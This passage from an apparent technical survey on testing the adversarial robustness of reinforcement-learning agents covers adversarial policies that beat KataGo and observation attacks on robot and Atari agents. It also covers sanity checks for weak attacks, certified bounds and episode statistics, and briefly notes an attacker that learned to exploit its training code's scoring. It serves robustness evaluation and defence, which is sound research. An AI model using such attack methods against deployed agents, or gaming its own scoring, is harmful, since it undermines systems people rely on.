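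The attacker starts as a random network and trains on its own moves in games against the frozen victim. When it searches ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. To avoid the failure seen in chess, it first plays early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to later versions and larger search budgets as it starts to win.

The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the defended program.

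A new attacker trained against the defended program won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Without this further test, the defence would have looked perfect. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is about to lose the whole group. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

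KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo trained on these positions and built two defences of their own. The first alternated between training the victim and training the attacker for nine rounds. The second used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

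In the table, visits are the victim's search budget, and game counts are in brackets where the papers give them. The last two columns compare the attacker's training compute with the victim's. "All training" includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from, and "new training" excludes it.

| Defence | Old attack's win rate | New attack's win rate | All training | New training |
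|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% (1,000 games) | 95.7% at 4,096 visits (1,052 games) | 10% | 10% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits (50 games) | 47% at 4,096 visits (400 games) | 13% | 4.5% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% | 3.3% |
| Positions from two newer attacks added, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 9% | 0.7% |
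| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 26% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% | 73% |

The compute shares use Tseng and colleagues' estimates. Wang and colleagues had put the first share at 14 per cent because they estimated that KataGo's training took less compute. The transformer's shares are so high because its training took only 563 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics card), compared with more than 20,000 for each KataGo network.

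The May 2024 version gives the cleanest comparison, because both attackers faced the same victim at the same search budget. After the developer added positions from the previous attacker, that attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent. A new attacker then won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. It needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, and its win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it. A developer who tested only with the old attacker would have concluded that the defence worked.

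Most of the new attackers still used rings, but changed their size or the stones inside them. These variations make little difference to a human defender, who can capture the stones inside the ring. One attacker, however, exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. After the developer trained KataGo on such positions, the attack won none of 200 games.

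The final victim of the nine-round defence hadn't learned to recognise rings in general, even though it could beat every attacker it had trained against. Each attacker in that series had started from the one before it. Resistance to a fixed attacker, or even to nine, is therefore no evidence of saturation, and the tester has to train a new attacker after the defence is finished.

### New attackers that get stuck

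A new attacker can also fail against a weak victim. Tseng and colleagues trained three attackers from different starting points against the final victim of the nine-round defence.

| Attacker | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | An early version of the first ring attacker, before it had discovered rings | 81% | 4% |
| Stall | The finished ring attacker | 91% | 5% |
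| Ninth-round | The attacker from the eighth round | | 59% |

The first two attackers, both trained after the defence, used different attacks and levelled off at win rates of around 5 per cent. A tester with only those results might reasonably have called the victim robust at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker showed that both had fallen at least 54 percentage points short of the best possible win rate, and it still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

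All three had trained against victims with at most 512 visits, so a higher visit budget in training can't explain the difference. Total compute might explain it, since the ninth-round attacker had used 7,337 GPU-days, compared with 1,401 and 2,434 for the others. But more training didn't always produce a stronger attacker. Against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, the attacker with 293 GPU-days of new training won 35 per cent of games, while one with 1,098 GPU-days from the same starting point won 27 per cent. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the longer run had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

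Similarly, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight of the nine did poorly, which made their victims look unusually robust, but the ninth-round attacker beat those victims too.

The training curve doesn't show when an attacker is about to improve. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against opponents with large search budgets. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict whether more training would have done the same for the atari attacker.

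Attackers can also learn to exploit the training set-up instead of the victim. The attacker that later found the gift attack first learned to prolong games until they hit the move limit, when the training code scored the unfinished board. After Tseng and colleagues counted such games as losses, the share that hit the limit fell from 59 to 22 per cent, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero. In several runs, attackers also won more often in training than in the final test because the victim's move-selection settings differed between the two.

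### What more access to the victim adds

The Go attackers have gray-box access, so they can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its weights. The attacker's search usually predicts each reply from the victim's network alone, as if the victim didn't search. Against KataGo with eight visits, the passing attacker won 15 per cent of games this way. The same trained attacker won 88 per cent when Wang and colleagues had it simulate the victim's full search at every step. Full simulation multiplies the attacker's computation by the victim's number of visits, so it quickly becomes impractical against victims that search more.

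An attacker with white-box access can also read the victim's weights and, most simply, copy them. The copy wins half its games against the victim without any training, but it isn't necessarily a good starting point for a stronger attacker. When Tseng and colleagues began training an attacker from KataGo's weights, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had made clear progress.

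A developer could also let the opponent see the victim's internal activations during play, as Casper and colleagues proposed in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The Go experiments didn't test this, so a white-box attacker might need less training than the table shows.

### Limiting the attacker's compute

A serious objection to measuring robustness by the best possible opponent is that worst-case returns may barely distinguish strong agents from weak ones. No practical Go program plays perfectly, so a perfect opponent would beat them all. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about chess, where a strong program that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. An attacker with unlimited training may also be far stronger than any the agent will ever face.

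At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version of KataGo beat the nine-round victim in 66 per cent of games, compared with 59 per cent for the ninth-round attacker. The higher win rate gives a tighter bound on the victim's worst-case return, but it mostly reflects that the defence had made the victim slightly weaker at ordinary Go. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' original ring attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness.

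Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to exploit an agent, and Tseng and colleagues turn this into a definition. The training-compute robustness of a policy π at level p is

C_p(π) = the least compute that trains an opponent to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games

The opponent may use no more compute per move than π does. Since nobody can try every way of training an opponent, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on C_p. With gray-box access, the victim's training compute is always a trivial upper bound at the 50 per cent level, because an attacker could repeat that training and get an equal player. With white-box access, C_p is zero at 50 per cent because the attacker can copy the victim without any training, so only higher win rates are informative.

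The atari attacker beat the nine-round victim in 81 per cent of games when the victim used 512 visits, with about 5 per cent of the victim's compute. The attacker used 600 visits, but only about half of those call the victim's large network and the rest use a much smaller one, so it kept roughly to the limit on compute per move. Even with no search, it won 13 per cent of games.

A tester making a saturation claim can include a compute limit in the threat model. The set A then contains only opponents that an attacker could train within that limit, so a better opponent that needs more compute no longer counts against the claim. The tester still has to search A well, since the stuck attackers above had used much less compute than the ninth-round one.

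An estimate of an attack's limit should account for trained attackers that are already available to download. Someone who starts from a published attacker only needs to train it further, which took less than 1 per cent of the victim's training compute for the May 2024 version of KataGo. Defences can still increase the compute an attack needs. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against the version trained on ring positions than against the undefended one.

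A training limit is also a poor guide to the effort needed to reuse an attack. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the first ring attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without help from a computer.

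## Checks that expose a weak attack, and bounds from the other side

The stuck Go attackers came to light only because someone had also trained a stronger one. A tester rarely has a stronger attacker to hand, but several cheap checks can show that an attack is too weak to rely on. Most of them use the fact that the worst-case return is a minimum over all allowed attacks. If attack b obeys the threat model and does more damage than attack a, then

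gap(a) ≥ J(π, a) − J(π, b)

A failed check therefore shows that the gap is at least a certain size, but passing shows much less because both attacks may be weak.

### Where the checks come from

Most of these checks come from work on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker. They listed symptoms, such as random sampling that succeeds where a gradient attack fails. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues included similar symptoms in a checklist for people who test their own defences. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor and colleagues took measurements while a gradient attack ran, for example to see whether the gradient had vanished.

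*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) calls such checks passive because they only look for signs that something went wrong. It proposes an active test, which builds a weakness into the model and checks whether the attack finds it.

| Check | Why it should hold | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The return doesn't rise as ε grows | A larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one | The tester compares noisy average returns, not the share of fooled images |
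| The attack does at least as much damage as random noise | Noise inside the box is an allowed attack | Noise acts at every step, so its effects can build up |
| More access doesn't reduce the damage | An attacker can ignore the extra access | An attack with less access may have a better objective |
| A very large budget ruins the victim | The attacker can show the victim anything | Some agents still earn reward when they can't see |
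| The attack finds a planted weakness | The tester knows that the weakness exists | The weakness may need several steps to exploit |

### A critic attack that does less damage than noise

In the 2021 results of Zhang and colleagues, the critic attack clearly failed against their SA-PPO agent on Hopper at ε = 0.075. The agent's return was 3,705 ± 2 without an attack and 3,789 ± 15 under the critic attack, but uniform random noise reduced it to 2,710 ± 801.

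Leaving the observations unchanged is also an allowed attack, so the critic attack was at least 84 points short of the strongest one. The comparison with noise raises this minimum to 1,079 points. Over 50 episodes, the standard error of that difference is about 113, so chance can't explain it. PA-AD later brought the same agent down to 856, which is 2,933 points lower than the critic attack did, so the noise check revealed only about a third of the known gap.

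An attack that beats random noise by only a small margin may also be weak. This agent scored 2,652 under the MAD attack, 58 points lower than under noise, and the standard error of that difference is about 164. Testing the agent with MAD alone might have revealed no more than testing it with random noise.

The Hopper result is part of a wider pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of agent on each of four robots, and the critic attack did less damage than noise to 14 of the 28 agents. Six of these differences are larger than two standard errors, and four of those six involve agents that had trained against the critic attack itself. On HalfCheetah, such an agent had learned to withstand its training attack and very little else, scoring 5,440 under the critic attack, 2,910 under noise and 447 under SA-RL.

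For two of the four, the agent's reported score is the same without an attack as under the critic attack, at 4,058 ± 1,410 on Walker2d and 3,469 ± 1,139 on Ant. Two separate sets of 50 episodes would almost never match this closely. Either the attack left the observations unchanged or the published table repeats figures by mistake. Anyone who finds such a match in their own results should first check that the perturbation isn't zero.

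### Less access but more damage

The snooping attack never uses the victim's gradients. In the version Zhang and colleagues ran, the attacker records 100 episodes of the victim's play, trains an imitation with the same network structure, runs MAD on the imitation, and shows the resulting observations to the real victim. Ordinary MAD uses the same loss but takes gradients through the victim itself, so it should do at least as well.

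The SA-PPO agent on Ant had a return of 4,079 ± 768 under the snooping attack and 4,662 ± 522 under MAD. MAD therefore fell at least 583 points short of the strongest possible attack, a difference of more than four standard errors. Snooping also did more damage than MAD to 19 of the 28 agents, although only three of these differences exceed two standard errors.

For a classifier, this pattern suggests gradient masking, because an attacker with useful gradients should do better than one who has to guess them. For an agent, another possible explanation is that MAD searches for the largest change in the victim's action, which may not be the most harmful one. An imperfect imitation could produce smaller changes that happen to reduce the victim's reward more.

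A tester can separate these explanations by recording how far each attack moves the victim's action at the same states. If the perturbations from the imitation move it farther, MAD's optimiser has failed to find the largest change. If they move it less but do more damage, the problem is MAD's objective, and more gradient steps won't help.

This diagnosis works only when both attacks have the same objective. SA-RL also needs no gradients and often does more damage than Robust Sarsa, but its objective is different because it trains on the victim's return under attack. Its advantage shows that Robust Sarsa isn't saturated, but not whether the victim's gradients are useful.

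### What a budget sweep can show

If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every attack within ε₁ is also within ε₂, so

J_wc(π, ε₂) ≤ J_wc(π, ε₁)

The attacked return can still rise with the budget, because a real attack may search the larger box badly. If it rises, the attack at ε₂ has a gap at least as large as the rise. The tester can remove the rise by reusing the perturbations from the smaller budget, but should look at the original results first, because reusing them also hides this sign of a weak attack.

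Andam and colleagues ran Robust Sarsa at three budgets on each of three robots. The table also shows the agents' returns without an attack.

| Environment | Defence | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,941 | 3,909 | | 3,796 |
| | Radial | 4,054 | 4,035 | 4,036 | | 4,028 |
| | Advis | 4,781 | 4,644 | 4,575 | | 4,119 |
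| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,366 | 1,363 | 1,079 | |
| | Radial | 3,487 | 1,004 | 859 | 820 | |
| | Advis | 2,600 | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 | |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 410 | 107 | |
| | Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 542 | 476 | |
| | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 | |

The only rise is half a point, for Radial on HalfCheetah, so the attack passes. Yet the nine rows mean quite different things.

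Radial's return on HalfCheetah stays near 4,030 while the budget triples. The agent could be robust, with actions that hardly depend on small changes in the observations. The attacker could also be stuck. If the attack's value function gave it no useful direction, it would add harmless perturbations at every budget, and the agent would keep earning roughly its unattacked return of 4,054. The budget check can't tell these cases apart, because it exposes a weak attack only when the agent's return rises with the budget.

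SA-RL and PA-AD also left this agent with about 4,030 at ε = 0.15, which suggests that its robustness is real. A tester without those results could measure how far the agent's actions move under attack and compare this with a proved limit on how far they can move. If even the limit is small, the flat line probably reflects real robustness.

The sweep also stops too early for Radial. Andam and colleagues trained each agent with the standard budget for its environment, which is 0.15 on HalfCheetah and 0.05 on Walker2d. Radial's flat line therefore covers only budgets within its training range, while Advis on Walker2d was attacked at up to twice its training budget. It would be fairer to attack Radial at 0.3 as well.

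The line can also be flat near the bottom. On Walker2d, Radial drops from 3,114 to 543 at the smallest budget and hardly changes at larger ones. Robust Sarsa may have done nearly all the damage possible, or it may have learned only how to make the robot fall over.

A steep fall in return doesn't prove that an attack has reached its limit either. Under Robust Sarsa, the Advis agent's return on Walker2d falls from 3,190 to 910 as the budget doubles from ε = 0.05 to 0.10, so the attack clearly works on this agent. But SA-RL reduces the return to 2,155 at ε = 0.05. By linear interpolation, Robust Sarsa needs a budget of about 0.07, roughly 40 per cent more, to reach the same return.

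Sweeps take little compute with Robust Sarsa because it learns its value functions from unattacked play, and a tester can train them once and use them at every budget. SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries learn while attacking at a particular budget, so a proper sweep requires training a new adversary at each one.

### When the attacker can show anything

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so any working attack should fool a classifier every time. A limited budget can also be enough, since a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

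For an Atari agent, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker replace every frame with grey and leave the agent blind. A blind agent may still score points if pressing the same button happens to work, so zero isn't always the right return to compare against. The tester can choose a few fixed observations, show the victim each one for a whole episode, and record the returns. If the budget permits these replacements, a saturated attack must do at least as much damage as the most harmful one, allowing for the attack's margin.

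The victim's preprocessing can complicate this check. The example settings in Andam and colleagues' library clip observations to a fixed range, so increasing ε beyond that range has no effect. The attack can still replace one clipped observation with another, which should be enough to ruin most agents' performance.

This check mainly catches broken code and useless gradients. An attack may succeed easily in a huge box, where harmful observations are common, and still miss the few in a small box.

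### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues' test deals with this by putting a known solution inside the normal budget. For a classifier whose last layer is linear, it works as follows:

1. Take a clean image and sample random points near it, some well inside the ε-box and others on its boundary.
2. Pass them through the network up to, but not including, the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points, including the clean image, from the boundary points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
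4. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs have the same range as the original ones, because unusual output sizes can make weak attacks fail.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the clean image.

Every boundary point in the training set is now a solution, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The tester also makes about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries, for example 50 guesses for a 50-step PGD attack. If the guesses usually succeed, the test is too easy to reveal much about the attack's strength.

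Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Later attacks had already broken nine of these 11 defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke them with stronger attacks. The attacks that broke the 11 defences passed the test. A failure doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it means the evaluation is no evidence that the defence is strong.

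When a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the planted solutions must also get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still find them, so Zimmermann and colleagues add a reversed test, in which the attack must find an input that the detector rejects. Both tests would also suit an agent that switches to a safe fallback when its observations look wrong.

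Most policy networks also end in a linear layer, so the test is easy to apply to a single observation. Used this way, it checks only the optimiser that chooses each perturbation, so an attack could pass on every observation and still be myopic.

To test planning, a developer could retrain a copy π′ of the victim so that certain perturbations make it fail, but only in a part of the environment that it normally avoids. The attacker first has to steer the victim there, at little or no immediate gain. The developer knows one attack b that does this, can measure its return, and can compare it with that of the attack under test:

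gap of a on π′ ≥ J(π′, a) − J(π′, b)

Random noise should rarely trigger the weakness by accident. If a trigger fills one-thousandth of the box, noise has a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 steps. The developer should also build the weakness into the network's weights rather than add a separate rule to the code, because a separate rule would provide no gradient for gradient attacks to follow, and they would fail only because of how the test was built.

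### Problems with a known answer

A tester can check the attack code in a small environment without planting a weakness. If the victim is fixed and has no memory, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, and with few states a program can compute the optimal attack exactly. The tester then runs the attack code meant for the real victim in the same small environment. The attack gap is the difference in return between the two attacks.

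The two-branch example from the discussion of Robust Sarsa is a good first test. An attack based on the victim's ordinary values should reduce the victim's average return to 4.56, and the optimal attack reduces it to 2.64. If an adversary that is meant to train on the victim's return ends at 4.56, the code probably isn't passing later rewards back to earlier decisions. The grid world is a harder test because the attacker has to set up a loop.

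Small tests also catch mistakes in how the code applies the budget. Many robot agents receive normalised observations, computed by subtracting an average and dividing by the typical spread. If the published budget refers to normalised values but the code perturbs the raw ones, the attack may be much stronger or weaker than intended. Andam and colleagues' library saves the normalisation statistics with each agent, which makes this easier to check.

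Passing an exact test doesn't show that an attack will work on a larger problem. SA-RL, for instance, could pass on a grid and still fail on Atari frames, where it must learn to control thousands of pixels. The test is most useful when an attack fails it, because the tester then knows that the problem lies in the method or its code, not in the size of the task.

### Bounding the worst case from below

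Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. A certificate provides a lower bound L, and together they form a bracket:

L ≤ J_wc(π) ≤ J(π, a)

The attack gap can't be larger than J(π, a) − L. If this difference is below the tester's margin, the attack is saturated for the whole threat model, including attack families that nobody has tried.

Convex relaxation is one way to get a certificate. The simplest version passes an interval for each input through the network. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the outputs. The limits are valid but often too wide, because the method doesn't track which parts of the network depend on the same input. For example, x₁ − x₁ is always zero, but if the two copies pass through separate neurons, the method gives a range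 from −0.2 to 0.2. Tighter methods, such as CROWN, track some of these dependencies.

The limits prove that a DQN agent's action won't change when the lowest possible Q-value of its preferred action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action. If this holds at every step of an unattacked episode, no attack can make the agent depart from that episode. The first action can't change, so the agent reaches the same second state, where its action can't change either, and so on to the end.

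| Victim | Lower bound | Attacked return | Scope of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, Pong | 21 | 21 | Episodes with every action certified, ε = 1/255 |
| SA-DQN, Freeway | 30 | 30 | Episodes with every action certified, ε = 1/255 |
| DQN, MountainCar | −200 | −199.45 | Any attack, from the scoring rules alone |

The Pong and Freeway agents come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, and the MountainCar result comes from PA-AD. In Pong and Freeway, the upper and lower bounds meet, but only for the episodes that the proof covers. An attacker might still be able to change an agent's action in an episode that begins from an untested starting position.

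The tester can extend the result to the average return statistically. Suppose that 50 independent Pong episodes all end with a score of 21 and have every action certified. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 94.2 per cent of all episodes share both properties. Even if an attacker could force a score of −21 in all the rest, the average would be at least 18.6. The result is now a useful range, from 18.6 to 21, instead of an exact value.

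An agent can have nearly all its actions certified and still have far less of its return guaranteed. The BankHeist agent had 98.4 per cent of its actions certified. If the other 1.6 per cent were spread at random, the first action that an attacker might change would come after about 62 steps on average. From there, the attacker could lead the agent into states that the unattacked episode never reached and the proof didn't cover. In RoadRunner, with 47.5 per cent certified, the guarantee would end after about two steps.

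Agents with continuous actions are even harder to certify. The relaxation gives a range for each joint's command, and almost any perturbation changes the command a little. To prove anything about the return, the tester also needs to know where each possible action would lead.

WocaR-RL approaches this through a worst-case value function. It uses relaxation to find a range of actions that contains everything an attacker could cause, and learns

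Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ · min over a′ in the range at s′ of Q(s′, a′)]

An exact solution would give a valid lower bound for an agent that doesn't randomise its actions, because including too many actions can only lower the minimum. But the method trains a neural network on a sample of play and searches for the minimum by gradient descent, so its values are only estimates. Andam and colleagues also found that the original code computed the range for a budget of 0.01 in every environment, well below the 0.05 to 0.15 used in the usual robot tests.

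In an environment like MountainCar, a tester could solve this equation on a fine grid. The car has three actions and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so a grid of 200 by 200 states needs only 24 million calculations. Solving the equation with every action that relaxation can't rule out gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, and solving it with only the actions that an actual perturbation has caused gives an upper bound. Both bounds are subject to error from the grid.

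### Certificates from added noise

Smoothing avoids the need to bound the network's outputs. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation before it acts. A small perturbation then only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy observations, which limits how much the agent's behaviour can change.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing to certify single actions and the total reward over a limited number of steps. One of its methods follows every sequence of actions that an attacker might cause and finds the lowest total reward. This method requires an environment without randomness, so that each sequence has only one outcome.

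*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the return of a whole episode, even when the attacker adapts to what has happened so far. The attacker has a single budget B for the episode, which limits the combined length of all its perturbations:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

If the noisy agent reaches some target return with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack it still reaches the target with a probability of at least

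Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p = 0.99 and B = σ, the guaranteed probability is 91 per cent. It falls to 63 per cent when B = 2σ, and to less than 1 per cent when B = 5σ.

This guarantee covers a different threat model from the usual tests on robots. On Walker2d, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can move each of 17 coordinates by 0.05 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the combined length is

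0.05 · √(17 · 1,000) ≈ 6.5

To guarantee a 90 per cent chance of reaching the target against this attacker, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of about 6.2. If its normalised observations typically vary by about 1, that much noise would obscure them. A certificate for B = 0.2 may therefore be sound but give no useful bound for the standard attack.

A smoothing certificate also applies only to the agent that adds the noise. The attack that supplies the upper bound must therefore target that same agent, not the original policy.

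### Why a generic bound rarely helps

A bound that works for any environment would spare the tester all this trouble. One candidate is the 2020 bound by Zhang and colleagues from the discussion of gradient steps. Andam and colleagues found an error in its constant and proved a corrected version:

J(π) − J_wc(π) ≤ [2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²] · D

J(π) is the victim's expected discounted return without an attack. D is the total variation distance between the victim's normal action probabilities and those under the strongest attack, averaged over the states the victim visits without an attack. The older bound used the maximum over all states, so the new one is easier to estimate from ordinary play. The tester can find an upper limit on D with convex relaxation.

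With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. The bound therefore still reaches 200, the largest possible loss, when D is only 0.01.

For a policy with a single action drawn from a normal distribution, a total variation of 0.01 corresponds to shifting the mean by only 0.025 standard deviations. To prove that an attack can't reduce the return by more than 10, the tester would have to show that D is at most 0.0005.

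Deterministic policies are also still a problem for the bound. The agents in Andam and colleagues' final tests always take the mean action, so an attack that changes a joint command by one part in a million can make the bound useless.

A better proof wouldn't remove the problem, because in some environments the bound is almost exact. Imagine a victim that earns 1 at every step while it walks along a cliff path. Once it steps off, it earns −1 forever. It never steps off by itself, but an attack makes it do so with probability q at each step. Here D = q, and the attack reduces the return by

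2q / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − q))]

For q = 0.001, the loss is 18.2, close to the bound of 20. For q = 0.00001, it is 0.1998, slightly more than the 0.1980 that the older constant would allow, which confirms that the correction was necessary. A bound that uses only the environment's rewards must allow for a cliff, even if the real task has none.

Andam and colleagues also prove a bound that uses some information about the task. It replaces the largest reward with the largest advantage, which is how much better or worse a single action can be than the victim's usual behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.001, this bound is at most 1 if no action has an advantage beyond ±0.05, while the reward-based bound is 20. In the cliff example, however, stepping off has an advantage of about −200, so the advantage-based bound is much looser than the reward-based one. It also requires a proved limit on the advantage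 in every state, which is difficult to obtain for a neural network agent.

These bounds can still help in training. Andam and colleagues used them to train agents under a constraint on how much return they may lose to an attack. Their method estimates the largest reward or advantage from recent play and omits some terms of the bound, so the constraint is no longer guaranteed to hold. The table compares the tolerated loss with the loss under the strongest of their three attacks. Each agent's tolerance was inferred by matching its score under the Robust Sarsa attack across the paper's results.

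| Environment | Method | Tolerated loss | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 50% | 4% |
| | RaC-Radial | 20% | 37% |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 20% | 53% |
| | RaC-Radial | 20% | 43% |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 10% | 33% |
| | RaC-Radial | 10% | 17% |

Five of the six agents lost more return under attack than their training constraint was meant to allow. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constraint applies to the discounted return of a randomised policy, while the tests report the undiscounted return of a deterministic one. But treating the constraint as a certificate would have given a lower bound on return that was too high, since an actual attack had pushed the return below it.

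## How many episodes an estimate needs

Every attacked return is an average over a limited number of episodes, so it depends partly on chance. More episodes reduce this noise but don't close the attack gap, because they only make the estimate more precise for the attack used, even if that attack is weak.

### What a ± figure means

The standard deviation s measures how far single episodes typically lie from their average. The standard error measures how far the average itself would typically move if the tester repeated the whole test with n new episodes:

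standard error = s / √n

Running four times as many episodes halves the standard error but doesn't reduce the standard deviation. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Under the definition in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), if the tester ran the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true value.

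The ± figures in the robustness papers are mostly standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues report 2,908 ± 1,136 over 50 episodes for the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d under SA-RL. The standard error is 1,136/√50, or about 161, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±320. Narrowing that to ±100 would take about 500 episodes, and ±50 would take about 2,000. Andam and colleagues also report standard deviations, but over 1,000 episodes and alongside an interquartile mean (IQM).

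The Walker2d interval concerns only the average return under one particular adversary, so it doesn't conflict with the much lower return under PA-AD.

### Comparing two attacks

For two attacks measured on separate episodes, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent scored 1,130 ± 42 under Robust Sarsa and 1,076 ± 791 under SA-RL, over 50 episodes each. The averages differ by 54, with a standard error of 112. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −171 to 279, so the data don't show which attack is stronger.

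Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for comparisons like this, because it doesn't assume that both samples have the same spread. The test divides the difference by its standard error. Here the result is 0.48, and it would have to be about 2 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. They also warn that a non-significant result doesn't prove that the two are equal, since the sample may be too small to reveal a real difference.

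The chance of detecting a real difference of a given size Δ is called the power of the test. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, each attack needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

episodes. With Δ = 54, that is about 1,690 per attack, or 34 times as many as Zhang and colleagues ran. The requirement grows with the square of the precision wanted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, applies the same calculation to training runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

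On Hopper, an equal split wastes episodes because nearly all the noise comes from SA-RL. About 95 episodes of Robust Sarsa and 1,775 of SA-RL would give the same power with a total of 1,870 episodes, compared with 3,380 for the equal split.

These figures hold only if the episodes are independent, the averages are roughly normal, the measured standard deviations are close to the true ones, and the true difference is 54. That difference is itself a noisy estimate. If it is really 108, about 420 episodes per attack are enough, and if it is 27, about 6,760 are needed. Both averages were also the lowest of many, which biases each one downwards. A fair comparison would run the two chosen attackers again on new episodes.

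The tester may not need to know which of the two attacks is stronger. If only a difference of at least 300 points would change the decision, the existing interval already rules out a difference that large in either direction. PA-AD brought this agent down to 856, so trying another kind of attack would have been more useful than running thousands of episodes to rank these two.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms, because at the 5 per cent level, one in 20 comparisons with no real difference will look significant on average. Colas and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such corrections for large benchmarks. For the 28 comparisons of the snooping attack with MAD, the correction raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3.1. The result on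 Ant still passes, because snooping did more damage than MAD to the SA-PPO agent by over four standard errors.

### Returns that split between survival and collapse

In Hopper and Walker2d, the robot earns reward at each step and the episode ends when it falls. If an attack knocks it over early, it earns only a few hundred points, while a robot that stays up often collects nearly its full return. The average return can then be a value that almost no episode produces.

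A large standard deviation is often the only sign of this in a published table. Under SA-RL, the SA-Reg agent of Andam and colleagues on Walker2d had an IQM of 401 and a standard deviation of 2,097. Suppose that every episode ended at either 400 or 6,100, which is close to the agent's unattacked return. A share q of survivors would give a standard deviation of

5,700 · √(q(1 − q))

and this matches 2,097 when q is about 16 per cent. The ordinary mean would then be about 1,320. The IQM drops the top quarter of episodes, which here includes every survivor, so it would make the attack look about 900 points stronger than its average effect. The real returns are surely less tidy, but some large group of high scores must lie behind that standard deviation.

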